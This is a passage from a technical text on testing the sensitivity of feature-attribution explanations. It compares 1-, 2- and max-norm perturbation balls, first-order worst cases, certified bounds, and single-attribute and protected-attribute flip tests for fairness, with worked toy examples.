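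When readers use an explanation in several ways, it makes sense to require several measures to agree, as long as each adds something. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains the uncertainty of a type of language model, checks whether repeated calculations of an attribution match. It requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, a Euclidean distance of at most 10% of the reference vector's length, a rank correlation of at least 0.95 and a top-three overlap of at least 0.80, and describes these thresholds as operational choices. The cosine requirement is redundant, because any two vectors that meet the Euclidean one have a cosine similarity of at least about 0.995. For any single pair of explanations, the overlap requirement means that the top three must be identical, because sharing only two of the three falls below 0.80.

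## Testing all attributes at once: balls under three norms

Once the attributes share a scale, the tester still has to decide how to combine changes in different attributes. A ball lets every attribute change at once, and its norm determines how much a change in one attribute limits changes in the others. For the toy explainers A and B at a radius of 0.1, A is three times as sensitive as B under the 1-norm but less sensitive than B under the max-norm.

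Subhash and colleagues write max-sensitivity for any $p$-norm, while Yeh and colleagues originally used the 2-norm. The formula therefore allows all the tests below.

### What each ball allows

With four attributes and a radius of 0.1, all three balls let a single attribute move by up to 0.1 while the others stay still. They differ when several attributes move. If all four move by the same amount, the 1-norm ball allows up to 0.025 each, the 2-norm ball 0.05 and the max-norm ball 0.1.

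The 1-norm ball limits the total change across all attributes, so changing one attribute more leaves less change for the others. This fits someone who can put a fixed amount of effort into altering a record, provided that a unit of change takes the same effort in every attribute.

The 2-norm ball also limits the combined change across attributes, but it adds up squares, so a change spread over many attributes counts for less than the same total change in one. The limit on Euclidean length is the same in every direction. If a tester replaces scaled income and debt with their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$, the 2-norm ball still contains the same applicants, but the other two balls do not. This helps when the axes are arbitrary, as in the internal representations of a neural network, but matters less for a table in which each column has its own meaning. The 2-norm ball also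 fits independent, normally distributed errors of equal spread, for which all changes of the same length are equally likely.

The max-norm ball lets every attribute change by up to the same limit, regardless of how much the others change. For example, if a form rounds every amount to the nearest 100 euros, all the amounts can be off by up to 50 euros at once. A tester who needs different limits for different attributes has to use a hyperbox.

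### The worst case to first order

If the explanation varies smoothly, a small change $\delta$ moves it by approximately $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of the explanation's rates of change:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial E_i}{\partial x_j}.$$

For the gradient explainer, $J$ contains the model's second derivatives, so it measures the model's curvature. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) uses this connection to argue that training methods leading to flatter solutions also make gradient attributions more robust.

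Suppose the tester measures the change in the explanation by its 2-norm. Max-sensitivity is then approximately the largest value of $\|J\delta\|_2$ in the ball.

**The 1-norm ball.** $J\delta$ is the sum of the columns of $J$, each multiplied by the change in its attribute. Its length is at most $\sum_j |\delta_j| \, \|J_{\cdot j}\|_2$, where $J_{\cdot j}$ is column $j$. Since the $|\delta_j|$ add up to at most $r$, this sum is largest when the whole budget goes to the attribute with the longest column:

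$$\max_{\|\delta\|_1 \le r} \|J\delta\|_2 = r \max_j \|J_{\cdot j}\|_2.$$

To first order, then, a 1-norm test gives the same maximum as changing each attribute alone by $r$ and keeping the largest result.

**The 2-norm ball.** The largest singular value of a matrix, $\sigma_{\max}$, is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. By definition,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le r} \|J\delta\|_2 = r\,\sigma_{\max}(J).$$

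The worst change usually mixes several attributes, in proportions that standard linear algebra software can calculate.

**The max-norm ball.** The length of $J\delta$ is a convex function of $\delta$, so along any straight line it is largest at one of the ends. If one attribute has not reached its limit, moving it to one of its two limits therefore cannot reduce the maximum. Repeating this for every attribute leads to a corner of the cube, where each attribute has moved by the full $r$:

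$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le r} \|J\delta\|_2 = r \max_{s \in \{-1,1\}^d} \|Js\|_2.$$

There are $2^d$ corners, but opposite corners give the same length, so only half need checking. With 20 attributes, that is 524,288 corners, which a computer can check easily. An image has far too many corners to check, and no shortcut is likely to work for every matrix, because the problem is NP-hard.

The difficulty also depends on how the tester measures the distance between explanations. If the tester wants only the largest change in any single attribution, the answer for the max-norm ball is $r$ times the largest row sum of absolute values in $J$, which can be computed without a search.

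For example, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 + x_1x_2 + x_2^2$ has the gradient $(2x_1 + x_2,\; x_1 + 2x_2)$, so

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At a radius of 0.1, the largest change in the explanation within the 1-norm ball is 0.22, which comes from changing either attribute alone. In the 2-norm ball it is 0.30, from raising both attributes by 0.071. In the max-norm ball it is 0.42, from raising both by 0.1. Raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by the same amount also reaches a corner of the max-norm ball, but changes the explanation by only 0.14.

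### How the norm reverses a ranking

Explainers A and B are linear, so the first-order formulas are exact. Each explanation moves by a weighted sum of the changes to the attributes. Over a ball of radius $r$, the largest value of this sum is $r$ times the largest absolute weight under the 1-norm, $r$ times the 2-norm of the weights under the 2-norm, and $r$ times the sum of the absolute weights under the max-norm. A's weights are $(3, 0, 0, 0)$, so its largest change is $3r$ under all three norms. B's weights are $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, so its largest changes are $r$, $2r$ and $4r$, respectively.

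| Ball of radius 0.1 | A's max-sensitivity | B's max-sensitivity | A change that produces B's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 0.3 | 0.1 | one attribute rises by 0.1 |
| 2-norm | 0.3 | 0.2 | all four rise by 0.05 |
| Max-norm | 0.3 | 0.4 | all four rise by 0.1 |

A depends on one attribute, so letting the others vary doesn't raise its score. B depends equally on all of them, so its score under the 2-norm and max-norm grows with the number of attributes. With $d$ attributes instead of four, B would score $0.1\sqrt{d}$ under the 2-norm and $0.1d$ under the max-norm. It would overtake A at 10 attributes under the 2-norm and at 4 under the max-norm, but never under the 1-norm.

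Average-sensitivity and max-sensitivity can disagree even within one ball. B has the larger maximum in the max-norm ball, but if every change in that ball is equally likely, B's explanation moves by only 0.093 on average, compared with 0.15 for A's, because rises and falls in the four attributes partly cancel. The average is usually more relevant to random errors and the maximum to an adversary.

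Whether two attributes can swap places in the explanation can also depend on the norm. To first order, the gap between attributions $i$ and $j$ changes by $(J_i - J_j)\delta$, where $J_i$ is row $i$ of $J$. This is another weighted sum, so its worst case is easy to calculate in all three balls. Suppose the first attribution exceeds the second by 0.25. For A, the gap can shrink by 0.3 in any of the balls, so the order can reverse, but for B it can reverse only in the max-norm ball.

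*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) builds a training method on this gap. It bounds the gap's average along paths to changed inputs in a 2-norm ball, using the gap at the original input and the model's curvature. Reducing curvature alone is therefore not enough to protect a ranking, because two nearly equal attributions can still swap after a tiny change.

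A similar choice arises when a tester combines results over a dataset. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, study how strongly a model's output, rather than its explanation, responds to one attribute across many inputs. They limit the list of input changes by a $p$-norm and measure the list of output changes by a $q$-norm. If $p \le q$, the result is the largest absolute derivative in the dataset. If $p > q$, it is

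$$\Big(\sum_i |t_i|^\alpha\Big)^{1/\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{pq}{p - q},$$

where $t_i$ is the derivative at input $i$. Suppose one attribute has derivatives of 3, 0, 0 and 0 at four inputs, and another has a derivative of 1 at each. With $p = q = 2$, they score 3 and 1. With $p = \infty$ and $q = 1$, $\alpha$ is 1 and they score 3 and 4. Pizarroso and colleagues avoid choosing by plotting the results for all values of $\alpha$, after dividing out the effect of the number of inputs. A tester comparing explainers could similarly report all three norms.

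### When the first-order formula fails

The formulas assume that $J$ is nearly constant throughout the ball, and they can fail when it isn't. For the shifted ReLU from the earlier example, $\max(0, x - 3)$, $J = 0$ at $x = 2.99$, so the formula gives a sensitivity of 0, but max-sensitivity at a radius of 0.1 is 1.

A common workaround is to replace the ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation whose sharpness depends on a number $\beta$:

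$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta(x-3)}\right).$$

This gives $J$ a useful value, but the result depends on $\beta$:

| Model | First-order estimate | True max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 100$ | 1.97 | 0.73 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 1{,}000$ | 0.005 | 1.00 |
| ReLU | 0 | 1 |

The estimate is accurate for the smoothest version, which is also the least like the original model. It is far too high at $\beta = 100$ and far too low at $\beta = 1{,}000$.

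Decision trees cause the same problem because their predictions, and usually their attributions, jump at the splits and stay constant in between. Explainers that rely on random sampling cause a different problem, because estimating $J$ with a small step magnifies their random variation. If a tester changes an attribute by 0.001 and divides the change in attribution by that step, a random variation of 0.01 looks like a rate of change of 10.

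When the explanation is smooth, the error in the estimate shrinks roughly with the square of the radius. One check that takes little compute is to apply the predicted worst change, rerun the explainer and compare the actual movement with the estimate. A large difference shows that the formula has failed, but a small one does not rule out a jump in some other direction.

### The effect of dimension

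In two dimensions, the three balls of the same radius look fairly similar. The diamond fills half of the square, and the disc fills 79% of it. With more attributes, the cube becomes far larger than the balls inside it:

| Attributes | Share of the cube inside the 1-norm ball | Share inside the 2-norm ball | 2-norm distance to a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 79% | $1.41r$ |
| 4 | 4.2% | 31% | $2r$ |
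| 10 | 0.00003% | 0.25% | $3.16r$ |

With 10 attributes, if a tester draws changes uniformly from the max-norm ball, only about one in 400 will also be in the 2-norm ball of the same radius. An average over the max-norm ball therefore comes almost entirely from inputs outside the 2-norm ball.

Uniform noise shows the same effect. If each attribute changes by a random amount between $-h$ and $h$, the typical 2-norm of the change is about $h\sqrt{d/3}$. With $h = 0.02$, that is 0.03 for a table with 8 attributes and 4.48 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. For the image, almost every draw has a 2-norm between 4.46 and 4.50. A tester who adds this noise to an image and describes the test as a 2-norm ball of radius 0.02 is therefore making changes more than 200 times as large as the stated radius.

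### Converting a radius

For any change in $d$ attributes,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_1 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_2 \le d\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

These inequalities give the smallest ball of one kind that contains a given ball of another:

| To contain this ball of radius $r$ | 1-norm radius needed | 2-norm radius needed | Max-norm radius needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | $r$ | $r$ | $r$ |
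| 2-norm | $\sqrt{d}\,r$ | $r$ | $r$ |
| Max-norm | $d\,r$ | $\sqrt{d}\,r$ | $r$ |

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies these conversions to a guarantee about predictions. The guarantee covers changes of up to 0.05 in the 2-norm, but the attack it is meant to stop can change each feature by up to 0.05. In the max-norm, the guarantee covers only about 0.010 to 0.013 per feature, depending on the dataset. Covering the whole attack would require a 2-norm radius of about 0.19 to 0.26.

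Conversion is useful for this kind of one-sided claim. If an explainer passes a max-sensitivity test in the larger ball, it also passes in any ball inside it. But conversion cannot make two tests equivalent. For the toy explainers, the 2-norm ball that contains the max-norm ball of radius 0.1 has a radius of 0.2. In it, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4, so A is again more sensitive. A 2-norm ball with the same volume as the cube has a radius of 0.134, and there A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.27. Under the 2-norm, A scores 1.5 times as much as B at any radius, so no radius can reproduce the max-norm ranking.

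### Bounds on the worst case

*A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (Wang and Kong, 2023) uses the first-order approach to calculate how far an attack could move the attributions of image classifiers. Wang and Kong assume that the attribution is differentiable and linear throughout the ball, and they replace ReLU with softplus to make it differentiable. Their 2-norm bound is the formula above, $r\,\sigma_{\max}(J)$.

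For the max-norm ball, where the exact problem is NP-hard, they give two upper limits. The simpler one encloses the cube in a 2-norm ball, which gives $\sqrt{d}\,r\,\sigma_{\max}(J)$. The other is

$$r\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} |P_{ij}|}, \qquad P = J^\top J.$$

They describe the second limit as tighter, because $P$ is close to diagonal for the attributions they study. For one of their networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, the second limit averages 0.52 at a radius of 0.1, while the first would be about 9.4.

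The second limit is meant to be tighter, but it can be looser than the simpler one. The gradient of $f = x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2 - x_1x_2 - x_1x_3 - x_2x_3$ changes by at most 0.49 within a max-norm ball of radius 0.1. The simpler limit on this change is 0.52, and the second is 0.60. Both are valid when the attribution is linear, so a tester can calculate both and use the smaller.

Requiring the model's prediction to stay the same does not lower the 2-norm bound in their analysis. The worst change and its exact opposite move the explanation equally far, and to first order at most one of them can push the model towards the second most likely class. Their argument does not cover the case of several competing classes, where each of the two changes could lead to a different class.

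Wang and Kong tested the bounds with more than 10 million attacks on networks trained to resist manipulation. In the 2-norm tests with integrated gradients, up to 6.2% of the attacked attributions exceeded the bound for some networks, but the figure was below 0.5% for every CIFAR-10 network. They then measured the actual change in the predicted worst direction and used it to calculate a correction factor for the bound. No attack exceeded the corrected bound. This is the same check as running the explainer again at the predicted worst change, so it tests only one direction and doesn't guarantee anything about the others. No attack exceeded the max-norm bound, which is looser.

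In their results, changing the norm also reversed a ranking of real networks. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.05, they compared networks trained with two defences, TRADES and ART. The average 2-norm bound was 0.51 for TRADES and 0.36 for ART, so ART looked more stable. The max-norm bounds favoured TRADES, at 2.22 against 2.82 for ART. The data, explainer and nominal radius were the same under both norms.

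They also convert a bound $T$ on the Euclidean change into a bound on the cosine distance:

$$1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{T^2}{\|E(f, x)\|_2^2}}.$$

If the explanation can move by at most half its length, for example, its direction can turn by at most 30 degrees, a cosine distance of 0.13. The formula no longer applies once the explanation can move by its full length or more, because it could then point in the opposite direction.

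### Certificates

A certificate is a guarantee that holds for every input in the ball, and it should not depend on the explanation being linear. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) describes research on certified explanations as "still emergent", and in 2026 Sarpong and Commey still list a certified limit on attribution change as an open question.

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, set out to remove the linearity assumption of their earlier work. They average the attribution over a 2-norm ball around the input. If the input moves slightly, the old and new balls overlap, so the two averages share many of the same points. Let $h$ be the averaged attribution, $M$ the greatest possible length of an attribution, and $V$ the volume that belongs to only one of the two balls, divided by the volume of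 one ball. The average can then move by at most $MV$. From this they derive a guaranteed cosine similarity of

$$\frac{\|h\|_2}{\sqrt{\|h\|_2^2 + M^2V^2}}.$$

The formula is wrong. A counterexample is the one-attribute model $f(x) = |x|$, whose gradient is $-1$ below zero and 1 above it, so $M = 1$. With an averaging radius of 1, the averaged gradient is 0.9 at $x = 0.9$ and $-0.9$ at $x = -0.9$. The model's output is the same at both inputs, but the explanations are opposites, so their cosine similarity is $-1$, well below the formula's lower bound of 0.45.

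The 2024 formula is based on the mistaken assumption that a shift at right angles to the attribution is the worst case. A shift of the same length that points partly backwards can turn the attribution further. The conversion in their 2023 paper is correct and gives no guarantee once the shift can be as long as the attribution, whereas the 2024 formula still gives a similarity of 0.71 at that point. The guaranteed similarities they report for MNIST and ImageNet are all below 0.71 (the highest is 0.64), so the corrected formula gives no guarantee for any of them.

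Averaging may still help in practice. It raised the rank correlation between the original and attacked integrated gradients from 0.17 to 0.38 for an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10, but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.45 for a network already trained to keep its attributions stable.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify something simpler: whether each pixel is among the top $K$% of attributions. They add normally distributed noise to the image 100 times, run the explainer on each copy and record how often each pixel is in the top group. If they can establish with high confidence that one answer has a probability above a threshold $\tau$, the majority answer for that pixel stays the same within a 2-norm radius of

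$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, the radius is 0.10. The method works with any explainer and does not need derivatives. However, it certifies the majority answer over noisy copies, so a user who sees the ordinary heat map has no guarantee about it.

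Anani and colleagues tested 12 explainers on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. When they computed attributions for ResNet-18's input pixels, they could certify almost no pixels for plain gradients or integrated gradients. RISE, which covers random parts of the image and measures the effect on the output, had the highest share of certified pixels. Plain gradients computed at the network's last spatial layer also scored highly, but only because they produced nearly the same uninformative grid pattern each time. Certificates, like other sensitivity tests, can therefore give high scores to explanations that barely change.

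The certified ball is also very small by max-norm standards. A 2-norm radius of 0.10 covers a simultaneous change of only 0.00026 in each of an image's 150,528 values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 7% of one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Covering a full step in every value would require a radius of about 1.5. Methods designed for the max-norm also have difficulty certifying large enough changes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), which certifies predictions, attributes its small max-norm radii to theoretical limits.

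Some certificates with similar names guarantee other properties. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) uses software that tries to prove that the prediction stays the same when chosen features change within a radius, which doesn't limit how far an attribution would move. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) certifies rankings of training examples by their influence on a model when the training data changes, rather than the input. It could certify 0% of the ranking pairs with Euclidean distance and 68.7% with a distance based on the covariance of the model's internal features. The second distance gives more weight to changes in directions where the features vary little, so its ball excludes many of the changes that disturb the rankings most. The higher percentage is useful only if the excluded changes are unlikely to occur.

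## Testing one attribute: segments and cylinders

Many practical questions concern a single attribute. An applicant may ask whether the reasons she received would still hold if she earned slightly more, and an auditor may ask whether gender affects those reasons. Testing over a ball cannot answer either question, because a ball mixes changes in every attribute. The usual description of a single-attribute test can be read in two ways, which lead to very different tests.

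### Two regions with one description

Subhash and colleagues write that a spherical region becomes a cylinder when the distance considers only a single attribute. Later in the same review, they describe changing one attribute while all the others keep their values. These are different sets. If attribute $j$ can move by up to $r$, the second description gives a segment:

$$\{x' : |x'_j - x_j| \le r \ \text{ and } \ x'_k = x_k \text{ for all } k \ne j\}.$$

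A distance that considers only attribute $j$ is $\rho(x, x') = |x'_j - x_j|$. It puts no limit on the other attributes, so its ball is a cylinder:

$$\{x' : |x'_j - x_j| \le r\}.$$

If we add debt as a third axis to the earlier plot of income and age, the income segment is still a short line, but the income cylinder becomes a slab between two parallel planes, extending without end in age and debt. The name "cylinder" fits better when two attributes must stay close. For example, if the straight-line distance in income and age is at most $r$, the region is a round cylinder parallel to the debt axis.

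The applicant wants to know how much her explanation would change if only her income were different, and the segment measures this. The cylinder measures how much explanations can differ among other applicants who earn about the same as she does.

Every $p$-norm ball of radius $r$ contains the segment, and the cylinder contains every such ball. Max-sensitivity is therefore lowest over the segment and highest over the cylinder, although the scores can be equal. For the toy explainers, A's score is the same in both regions but B's is not:

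| Perturbation region | A's max-sensitivity | B's max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Segment: $x_1$ moves by up to 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Segment: $x_2$ moves by up to 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Cylinder: $x_1$ within 0.1, others within 1 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| Cylinder: $x_1$ within 0.1, others within 2 | 0.3 | 6.1 |
| Cylinder: $x_1$ exactly equal, others within 1 | 0 | 3 |

Testers will find B a third as sensitive as A if they interpret "only one attribute" as a segment in $x_1$, but ten times as sensitive if they interpret it as a cylinder, which also lets the other attributes move by up to 1 in either direction. Only 0.1 of B's cylinder sensitivity of 3.1 comes from $x_1$, the attribute being tested.

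The last row shows that reducing the radius does not make a cylinder small. As $r$ shrinks to zero, A's score also falls to zero, but B's falls only to 3. The local stability ratio fails in a cylinder because two applicants with the same $x_1$ are at distance zero, however different they are otherwise, so any difference between their explanations makes the ratio infinite. The tester should use max-sensitivity or average-sensitivity instead.

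### When a cylinder is useful

Suppose a bank prints one advice leaflet for everyone who earns around 30,000 euros, and the leaflet names debt as the usual reason for rejection. The leaflet is useful only if applicants with that income tend to get similar explanations, and a cylinder measures whether they do. A high score means that income alone does not determine the explanation, so the bank needs more than one leaflet. It is no evidence against the explainer, since people with equal incomes can be rejected for quite different reasons.

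The tester has to limit the free attributes in a cylinder. Otherwise, B's score is infinite, and the test includes impossible inputs, such as applicants aged 900. If the limits come from the range of the data, a single extreme record can determine the result. For example, if one person's $x_2$ is 10 above the original input's and the other limits stay at 1, B's score rises from 3.1 to 12.1. Average-sensitivity depends less on the extremes. If every change in the cylinder with limits of 1 is equally likely, B's explanation moves by 0.81 on average and A's by 0.15.

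It is often better to use only real applicants. The tester picks everyone in the dataset whose income is within the limit and compares their explanations with the original. This avoids impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Cylinders suit this approach because they contain enough people. If income is normally distributed, about 80 of 1,000 applicants are within 0.1 standard deviations of the average. If the four attributes were independent and all had to be that close to average, the expected number would be 0.04. But a cylinder can still contain too few people when it is far from the average. Only about 11 of the 1,000 would be within 0.1 standard deviations of an income two standard deviations above the average.

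A cylinder can also limit several attributes and leave one free. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, propose a fairness criterion of this kind for protected attributes, such as gender or race. If $g$ is the protected attribute and $x_{\text{rel}}$ contains the attributes relevant to the task, then for any two groups $a$ and $b$,

$$P\big(E(f, x) \mid x_{\text{rel}},\, g = a\big) = P\big(E(f, x) \mid x_{\text{rel}},\, g = b\big).$$

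The criterion requires each explanation to be equally common in every group among people who are alike in the relevant attributes. It compares whole distributions, so a few unusual people cannot determine the result as they can with max-sensitivity. But someone has to decide which attributes are relevant. If postcode counts as relevant, the test compares only people from the same postcode and can miss differences in treatment that arise because the groups live in different places. If every attribute except $g$ counts as relevant, the test compares people who differ only in the protected attribute.

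### Flipping a protected attribute

That last comparison is the main use of the segment. The tester changes an applicant's recorded gender, leaves the rest of her record unchanged, and compares the two explanations. A categorical attribute has no values in between, so the segment consists of a few separate points, and the tester doesn't have to choose a radius or run a search. An attribute with three categories needs two extra runs of the explainer, or more if the explainer is random. If the model stores the categories in separate 0-or-1 columns, the tester has to change the columns together, or the record will describe someone in two categories or none.

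When a test varies a single attribute, such as gender, a large change in the explanation may be correct, depending on the model, whereas in other sensitivity tests it usually counts as a bad sign. If the model treats men and women differently, a good explainer should give them different explanations. Subhash and colleagues suggest that the model may be unfair if a faithful explanation changes with gender when the model was not supposed to use it.

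Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2021), in *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?*, turn this idea into a formula. Their principle is that explanations of a fair model should not raise false alarms, and explanations of an unfair model should not make it look harmless. If $x'$ is the input with only the group changed, they require

$$E(f, x) - E(f, x') \approx f(x) - f(x').$$

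The explanation should change about as much as the model's output. The constant explanation, which gets a perfect score on the usual measures, fails this test whenever the flip changes the output.

Their own example shows what the criterion can detect. A model accepts members of one group if a certain attribute exceeds 6 and members of the other if it exceeds 5. If the groups are equally large, an explainer that fits one boundary to both groups will put it at about 5.5, which is wrong for each. When Dai and colleagues ran LIME on data in which the first group made up 27% of the population, its boundary was close to 5, so the explanations were worse for the minority. For someone whose value is 5.7, flipping the group changes the model's decision, but an explanation with a boundary of 5.5 predicts acceptance both times, so the criterion correctly reports a mismatch.

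### Comparing a change in explanation with a change in output

In that example, both sides of the formula are predictions, one side from the model and the other from the simple stand-in model that serves as the explanation. With attributions, the left side is a list of $d$ numbers and the right side is a single number. The units differ too, so recording income in thousands of euros rather than euros makes its gradient attribution 1,000 times as large but leaves the change in output the same. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that how to judge the similarity is an open question.

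The mismatch matters even when the units are not a problem. Suppose income $x_1$ is 2 on some scale, $g$ is 0 or 1 and is treated as a number, and the explanation is the gradient.

| Model | Flip changes the output by | Flip changes the explanation by |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1 + 0.2g$ | 0.2 | 0 |
| $x_1 + g(x_1 - 2)$ | 0 | 1 |

The second model gives one group a bonus of 0.2. The gradient correctly attributes 0.2 to $g$, but it is the same for both groups, so it fails the criterion. In the third model, income counts twice as much for one group as for the other. The two scores are equal at an income of 2, but the gradient correctly shows that another unit of income would add 1 to one applicant's score and 2 to the other's. The criterion treats this difference as a false alarm, although an auditor would want to know about it. Popoola and Sheppard's criterion diagnoses the third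 model better, since two people with the same income get different explanations. But it finds nothing wrong with the second model if the tester uses gradients.

Summing the attributions puts both sides in the same units but makes the test uninformative for SHAP. Exact SHAP attributions sum to the prediction minus a baseline, so if both inputs have the same baseline, the sum changes by exactly as much as the output, even when SHAP attributes the whole effect of gender to income.

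Dai and colleagues also added a fairness penalty to LIME and tried it on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. The penalty in the experiment was the difference between the model and its explanation in demographic parity, which compares how often each group gets a positive prediction. Subhash and colleagues describe the penalty as encouraging the explanation to follow the model under a flip, but the experiment did not use that criterion. Dai and colleagues call the results promising, but they judged them by the same quantity that the penalty reduces.

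A test is more informative if it reports the changes in output and explanation separately, each with its own tolerance, along with the attribution given to the protected attribute. If only the output changes, the tester should check whether that attribution already accounts for the change, as it does for the second model. If only the explanation changes, the tester should repeat the flip at other incomes. The third model's outputs, for example, differ at any income other than 2.

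### Attributes that stand in for the protected one

Flipping a person's gender in the data leaves every other attribute unchanged. Real people of different genders may also differ in occupation, income and years in work, partly because of how others have treated them. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) asks whether a 27-year-old man with a 60% chance of a loan would have had the same chance if he were a woman, and describes gender's influence on other features as a trivial observation.

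*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a prediction as counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, with everything that group membership affects changed accordingly. Dai and colleagues use the same name for their criterion, but they change only the recorded group.

To find the counterfactual person, the tester needs a causal model of how each attribute depends on the others and on unobserved background factors. The tester infers the person's background factors from their record, changes the group, and then recomputes everything that depends on the group.

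Kusner and colleagues discuss the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. Let $g$ be 1 for that group and 0 for the other, let $u$ be aggressiveness, which the insurer cannot observe, and let $x = g + u$ be the preference for red. A driver with $g = 0$ and $x = 2$ must have $u = 2$. In the other group, the same driver would have $x = 3$.

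The insurer could base the price on $x$ alone, or on $x - g$, which equals $u$. Each attribution here is one attribute's contribution to the price.

| Price | Flip of $g$ alone: price changes by | Flip of $g$ alone: explanation changes by | $g$ changes with its effects: price changes by | $g$ changes with its effects: explanation changes by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $x - g$ | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

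The flip gives the wrong result for both models. It passes the first, which charges a group more for its taste in cars, and flags the second, which charges only for aggressive driving. The last column shows that the second model would charge the driver the same price in either group, but its explanation would change, because the contribution of $x$ rises by 1 and that of $g$ falls by 1. Dai and colleagues' criterion would therefore report a mismatch for this counterfactually fair model even if the tester replaced the flip with the causal change.

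Kusner and colleagues found the same problem in real data on 21,790 law students. One of their models predicted first-year grades using only earlier grades and an entrance exam, so flipping a student's race alone could not change the prediction. They then assumed a causal model in which race, sex and an unobserved level of knowledge all affect grades and exam scores, and generated counterfactual students from it. Changing a student's race in this causal model shifted the predictions, though less than for a model that used race as an input. Changing sex made little difference, because its estimated effect on the scores was weak.

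Comparing real people whose other recorded attributes match does not solve the problem. Suppose two drivers both have $x = 2$. One has an aggressiveness of 2, while the other has an aggressiveness of 1 and belongs to the group that prefers red cars. Kusner and colleagues stress that comparing two such people differs from asking what would have happened to one person.

A serious drawback of the causal test, however, is that many different causal models fit the same data. Kusner and colleagues concede that the assumptions behind counterfactuals are generally impossible to falsify, even with experiments on every variable. An auditor who reports that an explanation changed under the causal test is therefore relying on a belief about how gender affects income, which the bank can dispute.

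### What a flip still tests

Flipping the attribute requires no such belief. Popoola and Sheppard argue that nobody can establish the fairness of explanations from observational data without causal assumptions. But without those assumptions, the tester can still check whether a model uses an input column by changing the column and running the model again. If the bank's policy is that gender must not enter the calculation, one flip that changes the output is enough to show a breach.

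In an experiment in *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020), retraining a model with a penalty on the influence of sex completely removed the output's dependence on sex. The Shapley value for sex then correctly showed no influence. The model was still not guaranteed to satisfy demographic parity, because the retraining had encouraged reliance on proxies for sex. A flip test would also have correctly found no direct use of sex, but it would be a mistake to report that result as proof of equal treatment.

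Dai and colleagues make the similar point that an attribution score of zero for the protected attribute may only mean that the explainer has assigned its influence to a correlated attribute. They add that a zero can even be alarming, because some methods for making predictions fairer need to use the protected attribute. The insurer's second model, for example, uses $g$ to remove the effect of the group's preference for red cars from the price.

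A single flip tests only one applicant. A model could use gender only below a certain income, so the tester should flip gender for many applicants and report how often the output and the explanation change, as well as the largest change. If gender is not an input, it cannot be flipped, and the tester should report that instead of a score of zero.

### The case against changing one attribute at a time

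With numeric attributes, a tester can also use segments more broadly, changing each attribute in turn and taking the largest result as the explanation's sensitivity. Statisticians have long objected to this practice when testing a model's output. Saltelli and Annoni expressed the objection geometrically in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010).

If the possible inputs fill a cube with sides of length 1, a test that starts at the centre and moves one attribute at a time by 0.5 reaches the middle of each face but never a corner. These points all lie on the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, which in ten dimensions fills only 0.25% of it. The test covers even less than that, because it visits only the lines from the centre to the middle of each face, and these form a cross with no volume.

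The volume alone does not show that the test misses anything, since no practical number of points fills a ten-dimensional cube. If the explanation changes linearly, a cross is enough. One extra run per attribute then gives every entry of the matrix $J$, from which the tester can calculate the worst case in any ball. But a cross can miss changes that occur when attributes interact. UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016) gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for a particular combination of inputs.

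Explanations can behave the same way. The model $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 0.15)$ has the gradient $(0, 0)$ at the input $(0, 0)$. Raising either attribute alone by 0.1 leaves the sum below 0.15, so the gradient stays the same and both segments give a sensitivity of 0. Raising both by 0.1 brings the sum to 0.2, and the gradient jumps to $(1, 1)$, a change of 1.41. This change occurs only near the corner of the square. The 2-norm ball of radius 0.1 misses it too, because the sum cannot exceed 0.141 inside the ball.

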